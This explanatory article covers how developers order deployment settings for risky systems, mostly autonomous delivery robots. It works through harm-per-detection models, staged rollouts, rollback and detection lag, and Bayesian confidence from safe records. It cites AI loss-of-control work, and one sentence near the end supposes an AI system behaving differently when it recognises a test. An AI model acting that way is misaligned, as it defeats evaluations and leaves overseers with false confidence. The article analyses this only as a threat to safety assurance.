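# Choosing the order of deployment environments when rolling out risky AI

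## What is being decided when deployment settings are put in order?

Developers seldom release a new machine, drug or computer program everywhere at once if it may fail. They start in one place, watch what happens and then decide whether to expand. Deployment ordering means choosing which users, tasks and places get the system first, which get it later, and what the developer must see before expanding. The order matters most when the developer suspects that the system has faults but doesn't know what they are, because it then affects both how soon the faults are found and whom they hurt.

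A company that has built a small, wheeled delivery robot that drives itself at about walking pace could first deploy it on a quiet university campus, in a busy city centre or inside a hospital. Companies already run such robots in all three settings. Most people would call the city and the hospital risky and start with the campus, which may well be right. But "risky" covers several properties of a place, and a place can be high in one and low in another.

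The company puts a series of settings in order. A setting is the users, tasks, place, conditions and permissions under which a system operates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI, similarly defines a "deployment environment" as a use case together with its technical and institutional context. Naming a building is not enough to specify a setting. The review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* describes a study in which Mutlu and Forlizzi followed an autonomous delivery robot on an acute medical ward and in an obstetrics unit. Acceptance, workflow and perceived benefit differed between the two, and staff on the medical ward hardly tolerated the robot.

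### Four properties of a setting

Difficulty is how likely a setting is to make an existing fault produce a failure. A fault is a defect in the machine, and a failure is an occasion when the machine does the wrong thing. On 26 October 2026, a pavement delivery robot from the Tallinn company Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in the city against a red light. *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reports that Starship attributed the mistake to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. If that explanation is correct, the robot had the same fault on every daylight trip without failing, and the fault would never have caused a failure in a hospital corridor, which has no traffic lights.

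A setting is hard or easy only with respect to a particular fault, so calling the city centre "hard" means guessing that it will trigger more of the faults a robot is likely to have. The guess is reasonable. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025), which used a robot on a university campus, calls the campus network small and simple compared with urban ones, and *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes city pavements as busy and unpredictable. But Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) calls campuses "a chaotic, real-world proving ground". Both descriptions can be true, since a campus can have simple paths and unpredictable students. The same campus is also a different setting on a Friday night in term than it is in August.

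Consequence is how much harm a failure does in a setting, including whether anyone can undo it. In Tallinn, a bus driver braked sharply to avoid a delivery robot, and up to nine people were hurt when standing passengers fell, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The same article describes an April 2020 collision in Tallinn in which a robot struck the wheel of a turning bus and injured no one. In Chicago and Valence, robots have driven into bus shelters and shattered the glass, also without reported injuries, according to OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026). The harm in these city failures ranged from a struck wheel to as many as nine injured passengers. Failures on a campus can also injure people. The AI Incident Database lists a 2024 report of a robot at Arizona State University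 that abruptly changed direction and knocked over an employee, injuring her. A developer that calls a setting low-consequence is describing the harm a failure there usually does, and worse harm remains possible.

Exposure is the amount of operation in a setting, which a developer may count in trips, patients, requests or hours. It can differ greatly between settings. At Ohio State University, 125 robots from Avride make about 1,500 deliveries on a typical day, Axios reported. Six robots in two Moscow hospitals made about 4,600 deliveries in three months, according to Moskva News Agency's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026). The Ohio fleet makes that many in roughly three days. A failure that does little harm each time can therefore do more total harm on a large campus than a more serious failure does in a small hospital pilot.

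The last property, reversibility, is strictly part of consequence, but an average can hide it. Money can replace a bus shelter but can't restore a patient who has received the wrong drug. A developer who combines both into one figure for expected harm may miss that the first kind of harm leaves room to learn and try again, while the second may not.

### Hard first is not dangerous first

Set exposure aside for a moment and the robot's possible starting points fall into four cells.

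| | Low consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low difficulty** | Lunches along quiet campus footpaths in daylight | Intravenous drugs along a fixed hospital route |
| **High difficulty** | Parcels through a crowded pedestrian square, with no roads to cross | Groceries across busy city junctions at night, among buses |

The word "risky" obscures the hospital cell more than any other, because the driving is easy but the cargo makes the job serious. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a hospital whose staff load bags of infusion fluid into a robot's compartments, enter the destination and send the robot along a preprogrammed route.

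Under a "hard first" policy, the new robot starts by carrying a parcel through the crowded square, where strollers, dogs and café chairs will probably expose its faults within days and most of the failures will be embarrassing. Under a "dangerous first" policy, it starts by carrying infusions down the hospital corridor, where it might run for months without a mistake, so that its maker learns very little, and then harm a patient. The usual argument for early contact with hard settings is that they reveal faults, which is not a reason to start in the hospital.

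In practice, though, settings that are hard for a robot are often dangerous too, because the crowds and traffic that confuse it are also the people and vehicles it can hurt. A developer who wants a hard setting where mistakes do little harm usually has to create one by restricting what the system may do there. For example, *Use of Robots in Critical Care* (Teng, Ding and See, 2022) reviews a study of the TUG, a self-driving medication cart that delivered most drugs but not controlled ones or those that patients needed immediately. This restriction limited the harm a failed delivery could do without making the hospital corridors any easier to navigate.

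*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), on AI systems that slip out of human control, argues that limiting a system's permissions and affordances (the means it has of acting on the world) will reduce the severity and persistence of any harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment environment that are relevant to loss of control: how critical the systems the AI touches are, its access to resources and channels, and its permissions. All three mainly affect how much harm a failure would cause. A company that ranked its settings by these features could sensibly order them from least to most dangerous, but it still wouldn't know which settings were likely to expose a fault.

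Ordering deployment settings is a way to work toward those the developer may be able to enter responsibly, so some settings do not belong on the list at all. The *Playbook* says developers should reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

### Moving forward and moving back

Adding robots is a different decision from adding places. If Ohio State bought another hundred robots for the same paths, hours and menu, the fleet would make more deliveries in the same setting. The extra deliveries would make a rare fault more likely to appear, provided that campus conditions can trigger it. A fault that occurs only beside an illuminated advertisement would not appear on a campus without one. Developers often change setting and scale together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether new problems came from the unfamiliar streets or the larger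 number of trips.

A stage is a period of operation in a fixed setting, and a gate is the decision rule for moving to the next one. The robot company might plan a first stage of 20,000 daylight food deliveries on campus footpaths. Its gate might require that no robot has touched a pedestrian, that engineers have explained every emergency stop, and that a named person outside the project agrees. The rule must also cover bad results, after which the company could stay in the stage longer, repair the robot and repeat the stage, or retreat. A calendar date is a poor gate because it lets the robots move on regardless of how they performed.

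In a rollback, the developer restores an earlier version of the system, or returns it to an earlier setting or a narrower set of permissions. The Machine Record notes that after the Tallinn crash, Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This partial rollback protects people at that crossing but leaves the fault in the robots, which might meet a similar arrangement of lights somewhere else. And no rollback can help passengers who have already fallen. A developer may be able to withdraw a system without being able to undo its harm, and a company that can easily shut its system off may be tempted to overlook the difference.

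How much harm a rollback can prevent depends on the detection lag, the time between a failure and the moment the operator can stop or repair the system. Suppose a fault spoils one delivery in a thousand. At Ohio State's usual pace, a one-week lag would let through about ten bad deliveries. At the two Moscow hospitals, which handle about fifty deliveries a day in total, the same lag would let through less than one on average. But one misdirected infusion may be much worse than ten misdirected pizzas.

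*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which concerns AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), treats a context as low-stakes if it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. This test is also useful for robots, and it shows why a delay in noticing failures matters so much. If it takes fifty failures to do serious damage, a developer who notices the fifth has time to act. A developer who reviews the records only every quarter may not, so for that developer the setting is not low-stakes in practice.

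A bus crash is at least easy to notice, though accounts of what followed the one in Tallinn differ. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that the robot left before the police arrived, whereas Starship said its telemetry showed the robot waiting beside the road for several minutes. Silent harm, which a fault does before or without anyone noticing it, is harder to detect. For example, a hospital robot could present the wrong compartment to a ward, and a hurried nurse could miss the label. If the patient gets worse and the doctors blame the illness, nobody files an incident report, so the robot's record stays clean and it moves to the next stage. The checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) asks organisations to log an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and observations before they deploy it, and warns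 that debugging is impossible without such records. Logs help an investigator trace a harm that somebody already suspects, but finding an unsuspected one requires a person or another system to check outcomes.

### Two intuitions about where to begin

Engineers who favour hard settings early worry about finding faults late. With five robots on the street, a bad sensor means five repairs and perhaps a new design. Starship Technologies (2026) reports more than 3,000 robots in over 300 locations, and at that size the same discovery disrupts shops, customers and staff who rely on them. People also become reluctant to change a design once so much depends on it. A long run of easy successes can make this worse, because it encourages expansion while serious faults remain hidden. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* states that fixing a failure in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, costs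 orders of magnitude less than fixing it in production. That is good evidence for finding faults early, but weaker evidence for finding them in public, since a staging environment has no bystanders. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives better support for using real streets, because it argues that a developer cannot fully anticipate, before deployment, how a model will interact with a complex environment. On this view, some faults will appear only in real use, and it is better to find them while the fleet is tiny.

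The opposing intuition is that developers should first gain confidence in places where mistakes do little harm. People in the street did not agree to be part of a test, and a developer who does not yet know how its robot fails should not put them at risk to find out when it could learn some of the same lessons on a campus, where failures would mean a few lost lunches. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends this approach for groups of AI agents, with stages that gradually increase the possible damage so that failures appear while they are "contained and reversible". It also warns that close human oversight during a pilot can mask problems that surface once the humans step back.

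Starship Technologies describes its own history this way. Its chief executive, Ahti Heinla, called "closed, controlled environments" the right foundation and said the company could now work reliably in open cities. His account calls for some caution because he was announcing a move into a bigger market. Companies choose the order of settings for commercial reasons as well as on evidence. A Starship executive told Axios that a big reason for leaving campuses was that they empty in the holidays, which left the robots with only about seven months of work a year.

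The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because one is mostly concerned with how difficult a setting is and the other with how much harm a failure there could do. Both could accept a difficult setting where failures do little harm, such as the crowded square with no roads to cross. They disagree when the only setting that would expose a fault is one where the fault could badly hurt someone. Simulation or close supervision may then provide some of the difficulty without the danger. Beyond that, the developer has to weigh how much harm a stage risks against its chance of revealing a fault.

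This choice arises in four established practices, whose settings differ widely. In clinical trials, researchers give an experimental treatment to successive groups of people and decide who goes first, at what dose and in what numbers. Robotaxi operators decide which roads, weather, hours and cities to add to the conditions in which their cars drive without a human at the wheel. Software companies use canary releases, in which a small share of users or machines receives a change first and engineers compare them with the rest. Developers of the most capable AI models use staged access, in which they open a model to successive groups of users or grant permissions in stages.

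## Which order finds faults at the least harm?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how a developer can weigh a stage's harm against its chance of revealing a fault.

Suppose a delivery robot has exactly one fault, which its maker hasn't identified. The maker plans a series of stages. Each has a detection probability d, the chance that it reveals the fault, and an expected harm h, the total harm the fault is expected to do during the stage if it is still in the robot. If a stage reveals the fault, engineers repair it and the later stages do no harm. Otherwise, the robot enters the next stage with the fault.

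### Harm per detection

People bear the harm of the opening stage whatever happens. They bear the harm of the next stage only if the opening stage missed the fault. With two stages, the expected totals are:

- Stage 1 first: h₁ + (1 − d₁)h₂
- Stage 2 first: h₂ + (1 − d₂)h₁

Subtracting the lower total from the upper one leaves d₂h₁ − d₁h₂. Starting with stage 1 is better when this difference is negative, which happens exactly when h₁/d₁ is smaller than h₂/d₂. The stage with the lower harm per detection, h/d, should therefore go first.

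The same comparison also works for ordering a longer plan. Swapping two neighbouring stages doesn't affect earlier stages. It doesn't affect later ones either, because the chance that the fault survives both neighbours is (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) in either order. A planner can therefore keep swapping neighbours that are out of order, without ever raising the total, until the list runs from the lowest ratio to the highest.

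| Stage | Detection probability (d) | Expected harm (h) | Harm per detection (h/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet campus | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Crowded square | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Night junction among buses | 0.6 | 12 | 20 |
| Crowded square, with an employee beside each robot | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Starting in the unsupervised square and then moving to the campus causes an expected 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 units of harm, while the reverse order causes 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The square is three times as harmful as the campus but six times as likely to expose the fault, so it goes first. The night junction is as likely as the square to expose the fault but does 12 units of harm. Starting at the junction causes an expected 12.4 units, and starting on the campus causes 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so in this case the campus goes first. The better order changes when the harm of the hard stage passes 6, so a company that can't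 tell whether its hard setting would do 3 units of harm or 12 doesn't yet know which order is better.

In both comparisons, the chance of finding the fault by the end is 64%, whichever stage comes first. A fault missed in both stages will do the same harm afterwards in either order, so that harm doesn't affect which order is better. The probability that the robot has a fault matters a great deal to whether the company should deploy it, but not to the choice of order, because that probability multiplies both totals equally.

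The supervised stage should come first. An employee walks beside each robot with a stop button, which cuts the expected harm to 0.1. This also lowers the detection probability from 0.6 to 0.4, because the employee prevents some of the failures that would have exposed the fault. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warned about this masking in pilots. The stage still adds little harm and removes 40% of the expected harm from the stages after it. Running it before the square and the campus lowers the total from 3.4 to 0.1 + 0.6 × 3.4 = 2.14. Running it last raises the total slightly, to about 3.44, because most of the harm has already happened. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar approach for regulators, who would first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the results of any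 trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm.

A company in a hurry might run the campus and the square at the same time. That causes the full 4 units of harm, because a fault discovered in one place is discovered too late to prevent harm in the other. In *Time-critical testing and search problems*, Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that when tests are of equal length, the only reason to run them simultaneously is to meet a deadline.

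### The rule in factory inspection and search

Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, traces the rule to factory inspection. In 1959 Price described an inspector who puts an item through a series of tests, and stops and rejects it at the first failure. Each test has a cost and a probability of rejecting the item, and Price wanted the cheapest sequence. He found it by calculating the cost of every possible sequence, and ten tests can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Mitten proved in 1960 that the inspector need only divide each test's cost by its rejection probability and run the tests in order from the smallest ratio to the largest. Agnetis and colleagues credit Boothroyd and Kadane with reaching the same result independently.

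Mitten's cost corresponds to h and his rejection probability to d. The factory stops testing at the first rejection, while a robot company repairs the robot and continues through the remaining stages. The calculation is the same because those stages no longer do harm. The important condition is independence, which Price defined as the result of one test not affecting the probability of passing another. Here, that means assuming that a fault missed on the campus still has a 60% chance of appearing in the square.

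Weitzman (1979) solved a broader problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. His searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes with unknown rewards. Each box costs something to open and may take time to reveal its contents, and she can keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman proved that she should give each box a "reservation price", the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops when she holds a reward larger than the reservation price of every closed box. If every box contains either nothing or the same prize, and there is no discounting, she should start with the box that has the highest probability of success per dollar. If finding the fault is the prize and harm replaces dollars, this is equivalent to the rule of starting with the lowest harm per detection.

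Weitzman also describes the least-cost testing sequence as a variant of a problem about a gold-mining machine that may break down after each mine. The owner should start with the mine that offers the most gold relative to the chance of breakdown. In an AI rollout, harm takes the place of gold and finding a fault takes the place of breakdown. The aim is now to find faults with little harm, so the rollout should start in the environment with the lowest ratio of harm to the chance of finding a fault.

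His main example could mislead a robot company, though. A firm can research two technologies, alpha and omega, before choosing one. Alpha costs less to research, takes less time and has a higher expected payoff, but the firm should research omega first, because that order has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. Omega has a small chance of a very large saving, which would make research on alpha unnecessary. Weitzman concludes that, other things equal, a searcher should try the riskier options first. This works because Pandora can ignore a disappointing box and lose only the fee and the time. A robot company can't discard an injury to a pedestrian in the same way, so his theorem doesn't support putting dangerous settings first.

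### When difficulty drops out

In the example, the square went first because it was good at exposing the fault. That ability would not matter if all the harm came from visible failures and the first one stopped the stage. If such a failure does harm c, then h = d × c, so h/d = c. The company should then order its settings by the harm a failure would do in each, regardless of their difficulty.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to test in hard settings early. Suppose a visible failure does 2 units of harm on the campus and 5 in the square. The expected harms are then 0.2 on the campus and 3 in the square, and the total expected harm is 2.9 if we start on the campus and 3.08 if we start in the square. Starting on the campus would still be better if the square had a 0.9 probability of revealing the fault. A hard setting is more likely to reveal the fault, but here we discover it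 only when it harms someone.

Silent harm, s, changes this. With it, h = d × c + s, and the harm per detection is c + s/d. Suppose the faulty robot often stops across dropped kerbs, and wheelchair users wait or go round without complaining. If this adds 0.8 units of harm on the campus, the campus ratio rises from 2 to 10, the figure in the table, because the campus seldom reveals the fault and d is therefore small. The square, with a ratio of 5, now goes first, provided that deployment there would reveal the kerb problem. Even a crowded square might reveal it no sooner than the campus does if nobody asks wheelchair users about the robot.

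Delay, the main worry of engineers who favour hard settings early, works in the same way, because a stage that is unlikely to find the fault will probably waste the time it takes. If each stage that begins with the fault still present adds harm k from delay, and we leave out the silent harm, the campus ratio becomes 2 + k/0.1 and the square's becomes 5 + k/0.6. The square then goes first once k exceeds about 0.36.

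Delay can also deprive the public of a useful technology's benefits, and economists who study AI adoption disagree about how much this should count. Much of the disagreement comes from how they think people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a possible disaster as time passes, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so it learns no more from one sector than from another. If sectors differ only in the damage they would suffer, the best order is from least damage to most. Adoption in this order is slow, taking about 40 years or almost 60 in their numerical examples, depending on how fast the technology improves. They justify the assumption partly on grounds of simplicity, and leave for future work the case where society learns from early use.

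*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models that case over two periods. The chance of discovering a harm equals the share of AI adopted in the first period. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 40% chance of also doing 3 units of damage. The first period then has an expected loss of 0.2, but it reveals whether the damage is real. If the regulator can then withdraw the technology, the expected gain in the second period is 0.6, or 0.54 after a 10% discount. This outweighs the initial loss, so adopting early is worthwhile. Gans finds that the case for adopting quickly weakens when adoption is hard to reverse, because the regulator may discover the damage but be unable to stop it.

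Gans's argument supports early use in general, but is less helpful for deciding which use should come first. If a developer would learn equally much from every setting, even an eager one should start with the least harmful. Using a hard setting early is justified only when the developer would learn more from it and has a reason to learn it soon.

The best order also depends on whose harm the developer counts. Suppose the company would bear only 3 of the 12 units of harm at the night junction, but all of the harm on the campus. Its own harm per detection at the junction would be 5, so it would start there. Counting everyone affected, the figure is 20, and the campus is the better place to start. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this can happen across an economy. If adopters lose least in the sectors where the technology does most damage to society, firms will adopt it in exactly the wrong order.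 A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption without correcting the order, but a temporary ban on using the technology in the most damaging sectors could correct it.

### Scale and detection lag

In the model so far, each stage causes a fixed amount of harm wherever it comes in the order, but real fleets usually grow. In the case with only visible failures, starting on the campus was slightly better. If the fleet doubles between the stages, the harm of whichever stage comes later doubles too. Starting in the square is then better, with a total harm of 3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.16, compared with 0.2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6 for starting on the campus.

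Scale does the most damage when detection is slow. Suppose a fault makes the robot fail on 1% of trips through the square, and the company reviews its records each evening, so it can't respond to a morning failure by stopping the robots until night. On the day it discovers the fault, the company should expect about one failure if the robots make 10 trips a day, and about ten if they make 1,000.

However, the smaller fleet takes longer to find the fault, about ten days on average, because it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of encountering it on any given day. The large fleet almost certainly finds it on day one. Still, a month at 10 trips a day has a 95% chance of revealing the fault. A company that spends that month in the square before moving to 1,000 trips a day can expect about 1.5 failures by the time it finds the fault, compared with 10 if it starts at full size.

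This is a good argument for a small early trial in the hard setting, but a weaker one for starting there. The company needs to begin with only a few trips in the square, which it could do during or after a period on the campus, provided the campus fleet's growth doesn't commit it to a large launch in the square.

A small dose also finds only common faults. If the robot fails on one trip in 10,000, then 10 trips a day will take nearly three years on average to reveal the fault. At 1,000 trips a day, discovery takes about ten days, and the company should again expect about one failure on the day it discovers the fault. So the company can expand the fleet in steps, using each size to look for faults too rare for the previous size to find. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, present an algorithm for expanding software releases in this way. It chooses what share of users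 should get a change at each stage, expanding as fast as it can while keeping the risk of exhausting a preset budget for the experiment low.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) reach a related conclusion for regulators in *Technology Speed Limits*. They model a firm that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others, and that can't reduce its scale once it has grown. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is to cap how far the technology can grow in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The model includes learning by waiting as well as by doing, since some side effects appear only after enough time has passed. For such a fault, a thousand trips in one day may reveal less than ten trips a day for a hundred days.

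None of this helps if nobody notices the failures. In 2025 a bug degraded a small percentage of answers from Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4. The bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact increased from 29 August, according to *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page. InfoQ (2025) reported that the trouble at first looked like normal variation in performance but turned out to come from three separate bugs. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The bug stayed at its lower level of impact for 24 days, which was ample time to find it before the impact increased if the company had been able to tell a fault from ordinary variation.

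### Where the model breaks

The assumption of a single fault is the least realistic. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) uses the same ratio to find the broken part in a machine that has failed, and justifies the assumption by arguing that two parts seldom fail at once. That is reasonable for a machine that used to work, but a new robot may have had dozens of defects since it was designed.

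When there are several possible faults, different stages may reveal the same ones. Suppose the robot's fault is equally likely to be one of three kinds. Either of two crowded squares would reveal the first two kinds, and only a night route would reveal the third. Each stage does 1 unit of harm while the fault remains. A planner who calculates the ratios only once will schedule both squares before the night route, for an expected harm of 1.67 units. But the second square can't reveal a fault that the first one missed, so putting the night route second lowers the expected harm to 1.33 units. Recalculating the ratios after every stage gives this better order.

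Even the recalculated rule may not give the best order. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that when test results depend on one another, no known method quickly finds the best order in every case. *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020) describes a guarantee that the recalculated rule's total is never more than four times the lowest possible, which still allows a lot of avoidable harm. According to *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026), no better guarantee is possible for a simpler version in which every test adds the same amount to the total. These results assume that a stage does the same harm whichever fault is still hidden, apart from a fixed weight for each fault, but real faults are less regular.

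Repairs can also fail. If they work equally often after every stage, all the ratios rise by the same proportion and the order doesn't change. But a failure in a crowded square may be much harder to diagnose than one on an empty path. Suppose engineers always fix the faults they find on the campus but only 40% of those they find in the square. The chance that the square stage leads to the fault being removed drops from 0.6 to 0.24, and its ratio rises from 5 to 12.5, so the campus goes first. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the company may then have to repeat finished stages. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, extends the inspection problem to allow for rework after a failed test.

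Some faults, such as misreading traffic lights, appear in only one setting. If the size of each stage is fixed, such a fault does the same harm whether the campus comes before or after the city, so starting with the city only means finding the fault sooner. The order matters when a fault does unnoticed harm in every setting but can be detected in only one. For instance, a robot might hand over the wrong bag everywhere, while only a hospital pharmacy checks the contents. Agnetis and colleagues show that the ratio rule still holds for this kind of search, with d now the chance that a given setting is the one where the fault can be detected.

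The company also has to guess d and h before it knows what the fault is, and success in one setting may change its guesses about the next. Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize" and that the best strategy could become very complicated if Pandora learned something about the other boxes by opening one.

Irreversible harm is a separate problem, because the rule minimises an average. Suppose one stage is certain to do 1 unit of harm and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing 10,000 units. If both are equally likely to reveal the fault, they have the same average harm per detection and the rule ranks them equally, even if the smaller harm is a lost lunch and the larger one is a bus crash that kills the passengers.

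## How much does safe operation in one setting say about the next?

The decision to move to the next stage often depends on a clean record. Suppose the delivery robots have finished their first 20,000 campus trips without hurting anyone. A limited trial reveals only common faults, so the company still knows least about the rarest accidents, which may include the worst ones.

### The mileage problem

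Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show, by driving alone, that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A car exactly that dangerous has a probability R = 0.9999999891 of getting through any one mile without a death, and Rⁿ of getting through n miles. Testers who want 95% confidence need n to be so large that this car would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

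n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and that distance would be enough evidence of safety only if nobody died. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet, because the testers would need to observe about 96 deaths.

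Common harms are much easier to study. Drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula, a fleet would need just under 4 million injury-free miles. Its record can therefore provide good evidence about injuries but almost none about deaths.

The 95% means that a car as deadly as the average driver would fail the test 95% of the time, not that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being safe. To calculate that probability, an assessor has to start with some belief about the car before the test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

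### Asking about the next stage only

Those hundred cars would need more than three years to drive even 69 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes the problem more manageable by considering how likely an accident is during the next limited period of operation, rather than the accident rate over the system's whole life. A company needs to know this likelihood when deciding whether to move to the next stage.

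The starting point is P, the probability before deployment that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Engineers might base P on simulations, code checks and the history of similar systems. P should never be 100%. Early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

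The system then completes T trips without an accident. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that the fault would have stayed hidden for all T trips. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the system has a fault is now (1 − P)x / (P + (1 − P)x). Over the next kT trips, such a fault would stay hidden with probability xᵏ and cause at least one accident with probability 1 − xᵏ. Multiplying the two gives the risk for the next stage:

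risk = (1 − P)x(1 − xᵏ) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value between 0 and 1 gives the highest risk. Spreading probability over several values of x can't give a higher risk than that. This is conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the prior beliefs they can justify and then accept the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

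Suppose the robot company sets P at 0.9 and wants to follow its 20,000 trips with another 100,000, so k is 5. A fault with only a 10% chance of having stayed hidden so far gives a risk of about 1%, because it would probably have appeared already. A fault with a 99% chance of having stayed hidden gives a risk of about 0.5%, because it will probably stay hidden in the next stage too. The risk is highest, at about 6%, when x is about 0.69, which corresponds to an accident roughly once in 54,000 trips.

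Before the first trip, any fault could be one that causes an accident immediately, so the worst-case risk is 10%. After 20,000 trips without an accident, the worst-case risk for the next stage, which is five times as long, is 6%. The company can repeat this process, and its total risk over all the stages, as estimated before the first trip, never exceeds 10%, because there is a 90% chance that no fault exists.

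In the method Bishop and colleagues describe, the confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which a clean record supports a required level of confidence. For a company to have 95% confidence over a horizon five times as long as past operation, P, its confidence before the trial, has to be about 0.92. For a horizon a hundred times as long, P has to be about 0.95, so nearly all the company's confidence has to come from before the trial.

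A simple machine in a factory or mine might plausibly be free of faults, but this is much less likely for a car that relies on machine learning in public traffic. For cars, the three researchers replace "no fault" with "an accident rate below some very low limit", an approximation that works for a short early period. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the rate is no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence of no accident during the trial, which gives a k of 3. If one test car runs for a month without an accident, the company can run three cars the next month. If those also have no accidents, it can run nine in the third month. After a third month without accidents, it has 13 vehicle-months of clean operation and a horizon of 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

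### Growth uses up the horizon

A larger fleet gets through its confidence horizon faster. If k is 5 and the fleet stays the same size, two clean months support the next ten. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, though, total operation grows with the square of time. After t months, the horizon lasts for another h months, where (t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so

h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

For k = 5, this is 1.45t, so a clean year supports roughly another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. The result is the same whether the factory adds one vehicle a month or a thousand, as long as the rate doesn't change.

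| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (k) | P needed for 95% confidence | Horizon in calendar time, as a multiple of past time, with steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 9.05 |

The drop is sharpest when a small pilot turns into a full launch. Bishop and colleagues describe a pilot in which five vehicles run at a restricted site for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months in total. With k = 5, this supports five times as much further operation, or 600 vehicle-months, which is enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. If the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, that horizon falls to about ten months. Starting at three a month and moving to ten after a year keeps it from falling below 15.4 months. The company would have 84 fewer vehicles at the end of that year, but more time to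 respond to bad news before its confidence was no longer justified.

### Trips of a kind the robot has never made

These calculations assume that future trips come from the same mixture as past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter accidents, and note that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a fleet will work. An AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test would also break the assumption, even if the test looked exactly like real use.

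Moving to a new setting deliberately adds conditions that the safety record doesn't cover. Suppose 20,000 of the robot company's next 100,000 trips will cross city junctions at night, and the campus record includes no such trips. In the worst case, the robot has a fault that only these junctions trigger. The fault had no opportunity to appear on campus, so x is 1, and it may cause an accident on almost any night trip. The risk is then back to the full 10%, as if the campus trial had never happened. Cutting the night trips to 1% of the stage wouldn't help, since 1,000 trips would still give such a fault plenty of opportunities to cause an accident.

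The company may reasonably think this too pessimistic, because many faults would appear anywhere. Suppose it splits its 10% doubt equally between faults that are just as likely to cause an accident on any trip and faults that only night junctions trigger. The worst-case risk for the next stage is then about 8%. More campus trips can reduce only the first half of the doubt, so the worst-case risk of adding the night trips never falls below about 5%.

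Even these figures hold only if the original 90% confidence covered junctions at night. If the engineers got the 90% from simulations of footpaths, they don't yet have a value of P for the city.

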